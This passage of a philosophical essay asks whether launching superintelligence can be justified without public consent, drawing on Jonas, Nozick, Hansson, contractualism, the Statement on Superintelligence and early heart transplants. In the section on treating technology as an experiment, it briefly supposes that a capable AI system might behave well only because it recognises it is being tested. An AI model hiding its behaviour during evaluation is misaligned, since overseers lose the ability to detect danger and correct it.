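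A veto over AI also affects other people. A man who turns down a bypass doesn't stop other patients from having one, but if he could veto superintelligence, he would be refusing it for everyone who wanted it, including dying people who would gladly take the chance. His defenders can reply that he leaves the dying no worse off than they were, whereas a developer puts healthy people in danger. This is a good reply, but it relies on a moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it, which consent alone does not provide.

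In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder faces much the same difficulty starting from individual rights. A right not to have any such risk imposed on us would drastically restrict everyone's freedom of action. Yet anyone who takes rights seriously can't treat imposing risks on others as generally harmless.

Hansson also objected that it is impossible to say precisely who the affected people are, which is a real problem for a motorway or a chemical plant but hardly for a risk of human extinction. His main complaint was that asking for consent presents the public with a finished plan to accept or reject, when people ought to help develop the alternatives. This complaint applies fully to AI, because a yes-or-no vote on one company's plan for superintelligence would leave out alternatives such as building it more slowly or building AI that does only medical work.

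Some philosophers reply that collective consent does not require individual vetoes if each person's say depends on how much they have at stake. People living beside a new motorway would then have more say over it than distant motorists. With superintelligence, everyone's life is at stake, so the same principle gives everyone, including the developers, a roughly equal say, perhaps with extra weight for the young.

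### From each person's consent to a majority's

In his 2025 paper, Häggström concludes that the bioethical notion of informed consent is poorly suited to engineering on this scale, but he still argues that AI companies may not go ahead without "democratically legitimate collective consent". Such consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it, and he saw neither condition being met. He adds that people would have a claim to be asked even if AI were certain not to kill them, because success would upend the labour market and transform every part of society.

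In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks for something more definite, the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He says that requiring everyone's consent is "tantamount to a blanket prohibition", which even he finds "a bit much". He presents the majority requirement as a continuation of his earlier insistence on informed consent, although the earlier paper had concluded that the concept doesn't really fit.

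The 2026 version fixes one weakness of the 2025 version, which did not specify whose elections should count. Most leading AI companies are American, but Americans are only about 4% of the people who would bear the risk. A world majority would include the rest, but no existing institution could hold such a vote.

Either version gives up the individual's protection. If 60% of 8 billion people said yes, 3.2 billion would face the risk without having agreed to it. In medicine, nine patients on a ward cannot vote to operate on the tenth. Democracies let majorities bind minorities, but this is justified partly because the losers can campaign to reverse the decision later, and nobody can reverse an extinction. For the same reason, everyone would lose the right to withdraw, however they had voted.

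It would also be difficult to make the majority's consent informed. A doctor can check a patient's understanding by asking him to explain the operation, but nobody can do this with billions of voters. The developers also cannot tell voters how large the risk is, partly because, as Häggström argues, no finite set of tests can cover all the situations in which a model will be used.

Collective consent keeps one important feature of the medical rule, that silence counts as a no. Someone has to ask, and the project may not proceed until people agree. At present, by contrast, a company may build what it likes unless a law stops it.

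A defender of speed could try to avoid the vote by arguing that people would agree if they thought about it clearly. Häggström expects the average person to be incredulous if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. He doubts that the answer would be even 1%. He cites no survey, and some old or seriously ill people would surely answer differently. But he is right that overriding the answer on the grounds that people are confused would be paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, only the kind that pursues radical life extension for people at a 95% risk of killing everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, informed consent replaced an older medical ethos that assumed the doctor knew best.

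### A stake that nobody may offer

The philosopher Hans Jonas reached a stricter conclusion decades earlier, partly by thinking about medicine. In a 1969 essay on experiments with human subjects, he argued that progress is an optional goal with nothing sacred about its pace. He granted that slower progress against a disease is terrible for those who have it, but argued that it doesn't threaten society. He applied similar reasoning to technology in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) and *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979).

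In the book, Jonas treats action as a kind of wager and asks what a person may stake. Strictly speaking, he says, nobody may stake what belongs to someone else. But nobody could live by that rule, because almost everything we do affects other people, so he settles for forbidding us to risk their important interests frivolously or for trivial ends. He is stricter about risking everything another person has, above all their life, which no one may do for their own advantage or even to save themselves.

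Jonas makes an exception for a statesman who risks his nation's existence in a war. The risk can be defensible, but only to escape a terrible future and never to win a magnificent one, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Most technological gambles do not qualify, because they are meant to improve on what we already have. Even the statesman may not use means that could destroy humanity. He can suppose that his citizens would agree to the risk, but future people cannot agree to their own non-existence, and Jonas calls it almost lunatic to assume that they would.

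Jonas therefore rules out ever staking "the existence or essence of man as a whole", in the English wording quoted in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books. His position differs from Häggström's demand for consent. Jonas allows that an individual may have a right to suicide but denies that humanity has one, so in his view even a unanimous vote of everyone alive could not authorise the wager.

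Jonas also anticipated the surgery analogy. An individual patient may choose a promising radical cure that could kill him, but humanity, Jonas writes, must prefer imperfect palliatives. Bostrom treats each person now alive as the patient, and all of them will die, whereas Jonas treats humanity as the patient, which outlives its members and has no fatal illness. For a woman with terminal cancer, a cure is not an optional improvement. But Jonas can say that her death, however bad, does not entitle anyone to risk ending the human race.

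Jonas was not even sure that a cure for ageing would be a benefit. In the 1972 lecture, he observes that a world without death would have to be almost without births, and so without young people seeing things for the first time. He stresses that he is raising a question, and he admits to a bias. Someone who wants to live for centuries may reject this part of his thinking and still accept the rest.

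Jonas's rule is too strict if he means it literally. He says that no possible gain makes even a possibility of ending humanity acceptable, which would seem to forbid Häggström from crossing the street. Elsewhere in the book he limits himself to serious and well-founded dangers, but he never says how probable they must be. The rule also gives little help if humanity is in danger either way. If Aaronson is right that AI might save us from some other extinction, building it could count as a rescue and fall under the statesman's exception. To make that case, one would have to show that the other dangers are greater than the danger from AI, and the prospect of longer lives would not be enough.

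Jonas makes two other points that raise problems for a majority vote. First, he argues that representative government answers only to present interests. "The non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless", he wrote, and a referendum of the world's adults would not change that. Second, he warns that technological projects gain a momentum of their own, so that we are free to take the first step but become slaves at the second and all later ones. If so, a vote held when superintelligence is nearly finished would offer much less choice than one held at the start.

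### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the demand to be asked became a public campaign when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

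The signatories were an unusual mix. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that they included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. A papal adviser on AI and two evangelical leaders also signed. The institute announced more than 15,000 signatures on launch day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* soon reported more than 50,000, and the institute's website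 later showed 134,015.

Some of the signatories argue much as Jonas did. The actor Stephen Fry said there was "simply no need" to pursue such a risky goal to get the benefits of AI, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". Both prefer AI tools built for particular problems, such as curing diseases. In the surgery analogy, they think a safer treatment is available. If narrow tools could not slow ageing or cure the major diseases, this argument would be much weaker, though Jonas's own objection would remain.

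Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, put the complaint about consent most directly: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He added that the institute had asked, and that people found it unacceptable. But the institute had polled only Americans, 64% of whom wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll is evidence of opposition in one country, but it doesn't show what people elsewhere think.

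The statement sets no threshold for "strong public buy-in", doesn't specify whether the public is national or global, and gives dissenters no way to opt out, so it is a weaker requirement than Häggström's solid majority of the world. But its two conditions resemble the sequence in medical research, where an ethics committee must find the risks justified before anyone asks a volunteer to consent. Neither public support nor scientific agreement on safety would be enough to lift the ban alone, so it would stay in place if the public were eager for longer lives but scientists still thought superintelligence unsafe.

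## Fair risk without actual consent

Other people's cars, aeroplanes and power stations put us at risk every day, and hardly anyone asks our permission. If these risks are legitimate, something other than actual consent must make them so. Philosophers have proposed several alternatives to consent, mostly with traffic and factories in mind.

A single case makes the proposals easier to compare. Suppose a company can launch a superintelligent system that has a 5% chance of immediately killing everyone, and it has not asked anyone for consent. As in Bostrom's simplest model, each person can expect another 1,400 years of life if the launch succeeds and another 40 if it never happens. Launching therefore raises everyone's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330.

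### What people would agree to

Hypothetical consent is the claim that people would agree to something if they were rational and informed, whether or not anyone asked them. Doctors rely on a similar idea when they operate on an unconscious accident victim. The legal scholar Charles Fried applied it to everyday dangers, arguing that people would rather live under rules that let them impose normal risks of death on one another than under rules that forbid all such risks. Each driver, for example, accepts a small chance of being run over by someone else in exchange for being allowed to drive. The philosopher Robert Nozick calls this argument a "risk pool" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

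The launch doesn't fit this bargain well. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or one person in 6,700, so a 5% risk of death equals more than 300 years of exposure to the world's traffic. The risk is also one-sided, because hardly anyone else will ever be able to launch a superintelligence in return. A defender of the launch could drop the idea of an exchange and argue that any rational person would prefer 1,330 expected years of life to 40.

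Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, replies that rational people follow different rules under uncertainty. John Rawls argued that people choosing principles for a society, without knowing their own place in it, would try to make the worst outcome as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise their expected well-being. Someone following Harsanyi's rule would accept the launch, while someone following Rawls's would presumably refuse, since the worst outcome is that everyone dies now. Hansson adds that if we assume everyone follows the same rule, then the rule decides the matter and the imagined agreement contributes nothing.

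The defender can answer that the gain is large enough to satisfy most rules. Bostrom's risk-averse people, for example, would still accept far more than a 5% risk if the only choice were between launching now and never launching. But that result assumes that people want to live for centuries and care little about later generations, and someone would have to check both assumptions.

Unlike an unconscious accident victim, the public can say whether it consents, and doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal however irrational it seems. Nozick makes a similar exception for refusal. He is willing to consider allowing acts that affect people without their prior agreement when reaching them is impossible or very expensive, but not when they simply refuse.

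### Agreement by use

Some people argue that the public has already agreed to AI by using it. This argument appeals to tacit consent, which people give through actions rather than words. A passenger who gets into a taxi, for example, agrees to pay the fare without saying so. But he knows that getting in commits him to paying and roughly how much, and he could have walked instead.

Someone who asks a chatbot to plan the week's meals is in a different position. She may know little about the dangers, or use the product only because she would fall behind at work without it. Her use might reasonably count as accepting some risk of bad recipes, but even if she is well informed and under no pressure, it doesn't show whether she thinks the chatbot's maker should build superintelligence.

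Many people go on paying for AI after hearing the warnings, and their money funds the research. This suggests that they aren't very alarmed, but it doesn't show that they consent to the risk, because giving up chatbots would not protect them. A person who never uses AI faces the same 5% risk as everyone else, whereas a person who never flies cannot die as a passenger in a plane crash. David Hume raised a similar objection in the eighteenth century to the theory that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He wrote that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. Tacit consent to the launch would require a way to opt out that people knew about and could realistically use, and people have no such way to avoid a risk to everyone on Earth.

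### Paying for the risk

Nozick asks why we don't let people do whatever they like to others as long as they pay for the damage. One reason is that full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than before, so the person who harmed him keeps the whole benefit of the exchange. If they had bargained beforehand, the victim could usually have gotten a share of it.

Nozick concludes that fear is another reason a society may forbid some acts even where money could make up for the injury. A man who hears that his neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger says he may break the man's arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month afraid. Even if the stranger fully compensates the people he injures, including for their fear, he pays nothing to those who were afraid but escaped injury.

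Nozick lists three possible rules for risky acts. Society can forbid the act, allow it if the person responsible pays those he harms, or allow it if he pays everyone he puts at risk. Nozick thinks paying everyone is fairest but would usually cost far too much to administer. Paying only the victims is more practical, and the law handles many accidents this way.

If a launch caused extinction, nobody would be left to pay or collect compensation. Nozick suggests that people could benefit from compensation for their death while they are alive by selling the right to it to a company that buys many such claims. But no company would buy a claim that pays out only after everyone, including the company's owners, is dead. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a developer no additional reason to avoid extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

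The developer would therefore have to pay everyone in advance. If people asked for an average of $10,000 each, the total would be $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. The developer might reply that the launch itself is compensation, since it gives each person an average of 1,290 extra years. For someone who wants those years, this could be more than full compensation. But a predicted benefit isn't compensation unless somebody guarantees it, and a person who doesn't want to live for centuries would get little in return for the risk. Nozick also says the best way to find out what people would have charged is to negotiate with them, so the developer would still have to ask.

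Nozick is better known for the principle that a society that forbids an activity because it might harm others must compensate those whom the ban puts at a serious disadvantage compared with a normal life. For example, society owes an epileptic who may not drive money for taxis. It owes nothing to a manufacturer who may not use a dangerous process if he has other profitable ways to work. An AI company that may not launch a superintelligence but can sell safer products looks much more like the manufacturer. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, argues that Nozick's account of when society may forcibly stop risky acts is radically mistaken, and blames Nozick's method of deriving justice from an imagined world without a state.

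### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases his version of contractualism on what people could reasonably reject rather than what they would accept. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Each objection must come from a single person's point of view, and many small objections don't add up to a large one. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Korbinian Rüger (2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A contractualist would save Ann, however many people would have headaches.

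Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Ex ante contractualists judge a principle by each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, while ex post contractualists judge it by the outcome for the person who ends up losing. In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach with a story about vaccines, which Rüger retells.

A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others, so we expect about 1,000 deaths. The third saves 999,000 children but is certain to fail in the other 1,000, whom we can already identify.

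Rüger scores a healthy life at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The second vaccine then gives each child an expected score of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, compared with 8 for the first. Any parent who thought only of her own child would choose the second vaccine, and Frick therefore chooses it too. We could tell each child afterwards that we had done what was best for him as far as we knew. Frick rejects the third vaccine because we could not say this to the 1,000 children we knew it would not protect.

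Judged this way, the launch resembles the second vaccine. If it raises everyone's prospects from 40 years to 1,330, nobody has a strong objection beforehand, and Frick's argument supports going ahead. But the argument depends on everyone gaining. A woman who is content with a normal lifespan, and would get nothing from a longer one, loses two of her 40 expected years to the 5% risk.

Her interests then conflict with those of a dying man who has one year left and would gain more than 1,300. Frick's approach is to compare their claims one against one, and the man's is much stronger. Because this approach doesn't add together different people's claims, his would remain stronger even if he were the only person who benefited, the other eight billion were all in her position, and giving him his chance meant 400 million expected deaths.

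Frick recognises the problem in a much smaller case. A miner is trapped, and the money needed to rescue him could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. That would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue the trapped man because he has the strongest claim. With 1,000 other miners, the rescue would mean 20 more expected deaths, and Frick agrees that his theory goes too far. He would let other moral considerations, such as the total loss of life, override it at some point. A launch with 400 million expected deaths and one beneficiary would surely be past that point. The launch is also harder to justify than the rescue because it creates a new danger, whereas the rescue only leaves an existing one in place.

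Rüger objects that if we may appeal to other principles whenever contractualism gives the wrong answer, it is unclear what contractualism adds. His more direct objection uses a case in which a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the 25 reinforced boxes, the people inside survive but are permanently disfigured, which lowers each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary glass box, contractualists agree that you should save her.

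Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage has an expected score of 25/26 × 10, or 9.62, if the villain shoots at the weak box, and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view implies that you should now let the person in the weak box die. Rüger sees no reason why it should matter whether the boxes are opaque. A defender of Frick can reply that every hostage would want you to choose this way, but this will not persuade anyone who thinks the person in the weak box still has a decisive complaint.

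### The outcome for the person who loses

Rüger prefers to judge by outcomes, but that approach seems to rule out ordinary activities. Richard Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path, never flies, and loses an arm when debris falls on him from an aeroplane. Ten million people live in similar places, each with a one in a million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten of them will suffer one. None of them benefits from air travel. Somebody will therefore have an objection to flying as serious as Jeb's, and no single passenger would lose as much from a ban, so it seems that we must ban flying.

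Endörfer thinks compensation can prevent this conclusion, because Jeb's objection is weaker if the principle that permits flying also guarantees him payment. He argues that Frick's approach has more trouble explaining the payment. If Jeb's only objection was to a one-in-a-million risk, he seems to be owed compensation only for that risk, which would be almost nothing. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

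Contractualists who judge by outcomes will not necessarily forbid the launch, even though nobody can compensate the dead after an extinction. Their verdict depends on which harms they count as foreseeable. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if each of *n* people has at least about a 1/*n* chance of suffering it. He also counts it as foreseeable if it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it. Both conditions hold for Jeb and his neighbours, whose risks are more or less independent.

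In the launch, however, either everyone survives or everyone dies. Each person's risk is 5%, far more than one in eight billion, but the probability that anyone dies is also only 5%. The harm is therefore foreseeable by one definition and not by the other. If it isn't foreseeable, Endörfer allows that even a contractualist who judges by outcomes might discount it as unlikely, and the large expected gain could then justify the launch.

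Someone who judged by outcomes and discounted only unlikely harms could reach a strange conclusion. They would forbid a launch that gave each person a separate 5% chance of death, because about 400 million people would be practically certain to die, but they might permit the original launch, which could end humanity. Each person's prospects are the same in both cases, and Frick's approach treats the two launches alike.

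Jay Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, describes a stricter version that never discounts harms or benefits for improbability. A person who might die in the launch can then object to death itself, not just to a 5% chance of it. But someone who would have lived for 1,400 years loses 1,360 of them if the company holds back, and only 40 if the launch fails. Measured purely in years, the objection to holding back is stronger, and would be even if the risk were 99%. To avoid this result, contractualists would have to hold that a person has a much stronger complaint against someone who kills him than against someone who fails to extend his life. Many already believe something like this, and Endörfer notes that people can object to a kind of conduct apart from its consequences.

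Zameska's own argument concerns people who may not exist. Suppose you must either fire a revolver at a man, with one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. The expected loss is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because we certainly owe the man a justification, but if the box is empty we owe one to nobody. Everyone alive today is in the man's position. People who will be born only if humanity survives are more like the box's possible occupant, so this approach probably gives them less weight than Jonas did.

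A system's design may already be safe or deadly, in which case the 5% measures only our ignorance, not any remaining randomness. Frick thinks this makes no moral difference. Steuwer's *One by One* defends a version of contractualism that discounts objections only for objective risk, meaning chances that exist in the world and not just in our estimates. If the design is in fact deadly, this version would leave everyone's objection at full strength. But it would be hard to apply before the launch, when nobody knows whether the design is deadly.

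### A fair system of risks

Hansson assumes that each person has a right not to be put at risk, and asks when other considerations override that right. He rejects the usual answer in professional risk analysis, that total benefits must exceed total risks, because it lets some people gain at the expense of others. In one of his examples, gas is leaking in a factory. The managers can send in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a one in 1,000 risk of death. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, so sending the repairman minimises expected deaths. Hansson argues that a rational manager may still refuse to sacrifice him.

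Hansson then tries requiring that each person gain more than she risks. This would rule out road traffic, because a stranger's driving endangers a pedestrian without benefiting her. He therefore allows people to exchange risks, as when each driver endangers the others and all of them benefit from being able to drive. People can also exchange different risks. For example, one person may live beside a factory whose products she never uses, while someone else lives beside the factory that makes the products she does use.

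Even a system that benefits everyone can be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other class lives in comfort. His final rule requires a risk to be part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Nobody has a veto under this rule because it doesn't require that person's consent.

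The launch works to everyone's advantage if we measure advantage in expected years of life. Whether it is equitable depends on who will receive the treatments, who will own the system and what will happen to people who lose their work. We can't learn these things from Bostrom's average patient. If shareholders got centuries of life and most other people got a few years, the launch could fail Hansson's test even if the risk were far below 5%.

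Hansson leaves it unclear whether a person must gain on average or actually end up better off. This makes little difference for traffic, where the dangers are small and most people do end up better off. He observes that good and bad luck even out only over many decisions, and that a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life is too large to even out. If the launch fails, the losers will have no later benefits to make up for their loss. Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it doesn't settle this case.

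It does require the company to justify exposing each particular person, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith, instead of only showing a favourable total. Ms. Smith may also reasonably doubt the 5% figure. Hansson points out that for someone outside a field, the chance that the experts are wrong can be the largest part of the risk. A man who has checked that a revolver is empty will say he knows it isn't loaded, but he will still object if someone points it at his head and offers to pull the trigger.

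### A technology as an experiment

A drug company must run years of trials before it can sell a new cancer medicine, but a technology company can often put a new product in front of millions of people with no comparable test. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Ibo van de Poel (2015) argues that introducing a technology people have little practical experience with is an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. A technology is easiest to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, people may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel therefore proposes introducing it gradually and correcting problems as they appear.

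Van de Poel shares Hansson's doubts about asking for each person's informed consent, and adds that the information people would need may not exist yet. He instead looks for the principles behind the rules of medical research: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly. He goes through the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki (the medical profession's international rules for research) and the main US federal criteria article by article, sorts their requirements under these principles, and rewrites them as 16 conditions for technology.

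Seven of the conditions are about avoiding harm. Before releasing a technology, its makers must use other reasonable means of learning about it, such as laboratory and field tests. They must then monitor its effects, contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, expand its use in deliberate steps, and be able and willing to stop. They must also avoid making society dependent on the technology or less able to cope with surprises. Two more conditions require a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibility.

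Van de Poel replaces individual consent with requirements that people be informed, that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that those affected be able to influence it and withdraw from it. He recognises that a majority might sacrifice a few people for the common good. The rights to influence and withdraw are partly meant to prevent this, as are his remaining conditions: vulnerable people must be protected, risks and benefits must be distributed fairly, and any harm must be either reversible or compensated.

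The launch would clearly meet the expected-benefit condition, and a parliament could approve it. But nobody could withdraw, and if the system began killing people, its makers could not contain it, reverse the harm or compensate anyone. A series of limited systems, each tested in confinement and released more widely only after good results, would fit the framework much better. Bostrom's proposal to study a finished superintelligence in confinement before launching it includes some of these precautions, but the launch would still be one very large step.

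Small steps help only if people can detect the danger while it is still small. A weak system might behave well because it lacks the power to do harm, and a stronger one because it recognises that it is being tested. Good results at each stage could then encourage people to take a step that kills everyone, leaving no one to learn from the error. Van de Poel warns that dramatic but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny self-copying robots consuming the planet, distract from more important ethical problems. That is a fair warning about remote possibilities, but a 5% risk isn't remote. A better reply to the objection that small steps can fail is that his conditions don't excuse a project that cannot proceed safely in steps. If its makers cannot learn about the danger without risking everyone, they have failed to contain the risk.

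*Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* (Oxford University Press) also notes that the idea of treating technologies as social experiments has never been formally tested in an institution. Van de Poel intends his conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override, rather than as a checklist, so someone in favour of the launch could argue that the 170,000 people who die every day are reason enough to override them. He would leave that argument to public debate, but he doesn't say how to organise the debate.

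## Early heart transplants and the limits of a patient's agreement

The first heart transplants fit Bostrom's surgery analogy better than his own example of a bypass. The patients had weeks to live, a new heart might give them years, and nobody knew how often the operation would work. Almost every patient agreed to it, or a relative agreed for him. Within three years, most of the surgeons had stopped offering the operation, although dying people were still willing to have it.

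### Boyd Rush and the chimpanzee

On 23 January 1964, James Hardy of the University of Mississippi put a chimpanzee's heart into a dying man named Boyd Rush. Morris (2017), in *The ‘first’ heart transplant*, credits Hardy with the first heart transplant in a human, nearly four years before the Cape Town operation that made the procedure famous.

Hardy had hoped to use a human heart. Garrison, Morton and Norman write in *HARDY, James Daniel* that he expected to get one from a fairly young patient who was dying of brain damage. But that patient was on a ventilator, and nobody on Hardy's team was willing to turn it off. When Rush's heart began to fail, Hardy turned to the chimpanzees he kept in reserve. He had some reason for hope, since a surgeon in New Orleans had recently transplanted chimpanzee kidneys into people, and some of the kidneys had worked for weeks.

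Rush was barely conscious, so his stepsister signed the consent form. She agreed to the transplant of a suitable heart if one became available. The form included a warning that surgeons had transplanted hundreds of hearts in laboratories but never one in a person. It did not mention that the heart might come from a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee heart Hardy used was too small to support Rush's circulation, and Rush died without waking after it had beaten for about an hour. Other doctors treated Hardy with "icy disdain", according to the Daily Maverick, partly because of what the form left out.

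The omission was serious because many people who would accept a dead man's heart might refuse an ape's. A relative who decides for an unconscious patient should try to choose as he would have chosen, and Rush's stepsister could hardly do that without knowing where the heart might come from. Hardy's team may have told her more in conversation, but she did not sign for it. Even complete disclosure would not have made the operation a good one, though. Rush was in shock, surgeons had just amputated his gangrenous leg, and the replacement heart could not keep a man of his size alive. (An animal's organ can also carry infections to people who never agreed to anything, a danger that doctors took seriously only later.)

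### The lion and the crocodiles

Louis Washkansky, a Cape Town grocer aged about 54, was able to give his own consent. He had diabetes and a heart twice the normal size, and he had already had two heart attacks. His doctor thought he had only weeks to live. According to an account by the reference publisher EBSCO, the surgeon Christiaan Barnard explained the transplant to him on 10 November 1967, and Washkansky agreed and signed the form. The University of Cape Town's *Sequence of Events* describes him as "willing and brave enough to take the chance" on an untried treatment.

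Washkansky waited three weeks for a donor. On 2 December a driver ran over 25-year-old Denise Darvall and her mother, killing the mother and leaving Denise with severe brain damage. Denise's father consented to the donation, and Barnard operated that night. Washkansky woke up and talked to his family, but he died of pneumonia 18 days after the operation.

By several accounts, Barnard told Washkansky and his wife that the operation had an 80% chance of success. He probably meant the chance of surviving the surgery. That was a reasonable guess for an experienced heart surgeon, and Washkansky did survive it. Barnard had no basis for estimating the chance of surviving a year, because nobody had lived with another person's heart before. But a patient who hears "80% chance of success" is likely to think about going home. Barnard could have been sincere and still have given the couple the wrong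 idea by not specifying what would count as success.

In his memoir, *One Life*, Barnard wrote that the decision is not difficult for a dying man. If a lion chases someone to the bank of a river full of crocodiles, he will jump in, convinced he has a chance of reaching the other side. He would never accept such odds without the lion. More than half a century later, Bostrom makes much the same point with his surgery analogy.

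Barnard's story explains why a dying patient agrees to a transplant, but other people can learn little about the operation's risk from his agreement. The man on the bank will jump whether the river holds two crocodiles or two hundred. In ordinary medicine, patients protect themselves and restrain overeager surgeons by turning down bad operations. Patients who think they have nothing to lose provide much less restraint, so someone who knows more about the operation has to judge whether it is survivable at all.

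The patient also has something to lose. Without the transplant, Washkansky might have had several more weeks with his family. Instead, he spent his last 18 days in hospital isolation, where staff irradiated him with a cobalt machine to prevent rejection. For Bostrom's average person, death is some 40 years away, which leaves a good deal of time to look for a safer option.

### A hundred operations in a year

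Three days after Barnard's operation, Adrian Kantrowitz transplanted a heart into a baby in Brooklyn, and the baby died within hours. By June 1968 surgeons in 13 cities, from Bombay to Valparaíso, had carried out 23 transplants. One recipient had lived for six months and three others for two months. Surgeons performed about 100 heart transplants in 1968, so roughly four-fifths of them came after these early results were available to any team.

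The number of heart transplants then fell sharply, to 18 in 1970. Surgeons had performed 166 by the end of that year, and 23 of the patients were still alive.

Published counts for 1968 run from 99 to 107. The total of 166 allows a rough check. Subtracting the two operations of December 1967 and the 18 of 1970 leaves

166 − 2 − 18 = 146

for 1968 and 1969 together. If surgeons performed 99 in 1968, they performed 47 in 1969, which agrees with the usual figure for that year. The higher counts probably come from differences in what people counted. Some authors start the year with Barnard's operation in December, and some count operations while others count patients, a few of whom received two hearts. Registries also received some reports late. None of this changes the picture, since every version has a peak of about 100 followed by a steep fall.

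Twenty-three survivors out of 166 is 14%, which is the share alive at the time of the count, not a patient's chance of living for any particular length of time. Some of the 23 had received their hearts only weeks earlier, while some who had died had lived much longer than that. Philip Blaiberg, Barnard's second transplant patient, survived for 19 months and was well enough to go swimming. The figure also doesn't show how many patients gained time, because that depends on how long they would have lived with their own hearts. For most of them that was probably weeks, so a transplant that worked for a year was a large gain.

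### Why the hearts failed

Surgeons already knew how to sew in a heart. Norman Shumway and Richard Lower had worked out the technique on dogs at Stanford University, starting in the late 1950s. They left the back walls of the recipient's upper heart chambers in place, which reduced the number of vessels they had to join. A competent team with a heart-lung machine, which takes over the circulation during surgery, could copy the method fairly quickly.

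Rejection was a harder problem than the operation itself. The immune system recognises proteins on the donor's cells as foreign and sends white blood cells to destroy them. The drugs of the 1960s limited rejection by weakening the patient's whole immune system. Doctors had to give enough to stop the body from attacking the heart, but if they gave too much, the patient could die of an infection that a healthy person would easily fight off.

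Doctors also had trouble telling rejection from infection. According to EBSCO, Barnard's team read American and European reports on the early signs of rejection before the operation and found them more confusing than informative. They monitored Washkansky's blood, liver, kidneys and lungs to set their own standard. Even so, when shadows appeared on his lungs, they at first attributed them to rejection and increased his anti-rejection drugs. He had pneumonia, and the extra treatment left him less able to fight it.

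Surgeons knew about rejection before they began transplanting hearts, but they had several reasons to operate anyway. Kidney transplants had shown that some patients could live with a foreign organ for years. The candidates were dying, and refusing them seemed heartless. Surgeons also stood to become famous. American teams were ready to operate when Barnard did so first, though he had far less experience transplanting hearts in dogs than Shumway or Lower. Surgeons in many countries then competed to perform the first transplant in their own, and some held press conferences about it. Harry Windsor, who would soon carry out Australia's first, wrote in May 1968 that a surgeon should ask himself whether ambition was among his motives before he started.

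The competition also made it hard to learn from the deaths. Dozens of teams performed the year's 100 operations, and many did only one or two. A team learns very little from one death about how to adjust the drugs for the next patient.

### The donor's side of the operation

Washkansky's agreement covered only his own operation and gave Barnard no right to Denise Darvall's heart. Her father's permission to take it was useful only if she was beyond saving. A heart deteriorates quickly once it stops, so surgeons wanted donors whose hearts were still beating on a ventilator, and by the traditional test those donors were alive. Windsor thought the decisive moment in Cape Town came when a neurosurgeon judged Darvall's injury hopeless, well before anyone switched off her ventilator.

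A doctor with a dying patient waiting for a heart has a reason to give up on the donor too soon. In 1968 a British conference, a Harvard committee and the World Medical Association each recommended that transplant surgeons take no part in deciding whether a donor was dead. Henry Beecher, who had exposed unethical American research two years earlier, chaired the Harvard committee. The committee also proposed letting doctors declare death when brain function was irreversibly lost, even if the heart was still beating.

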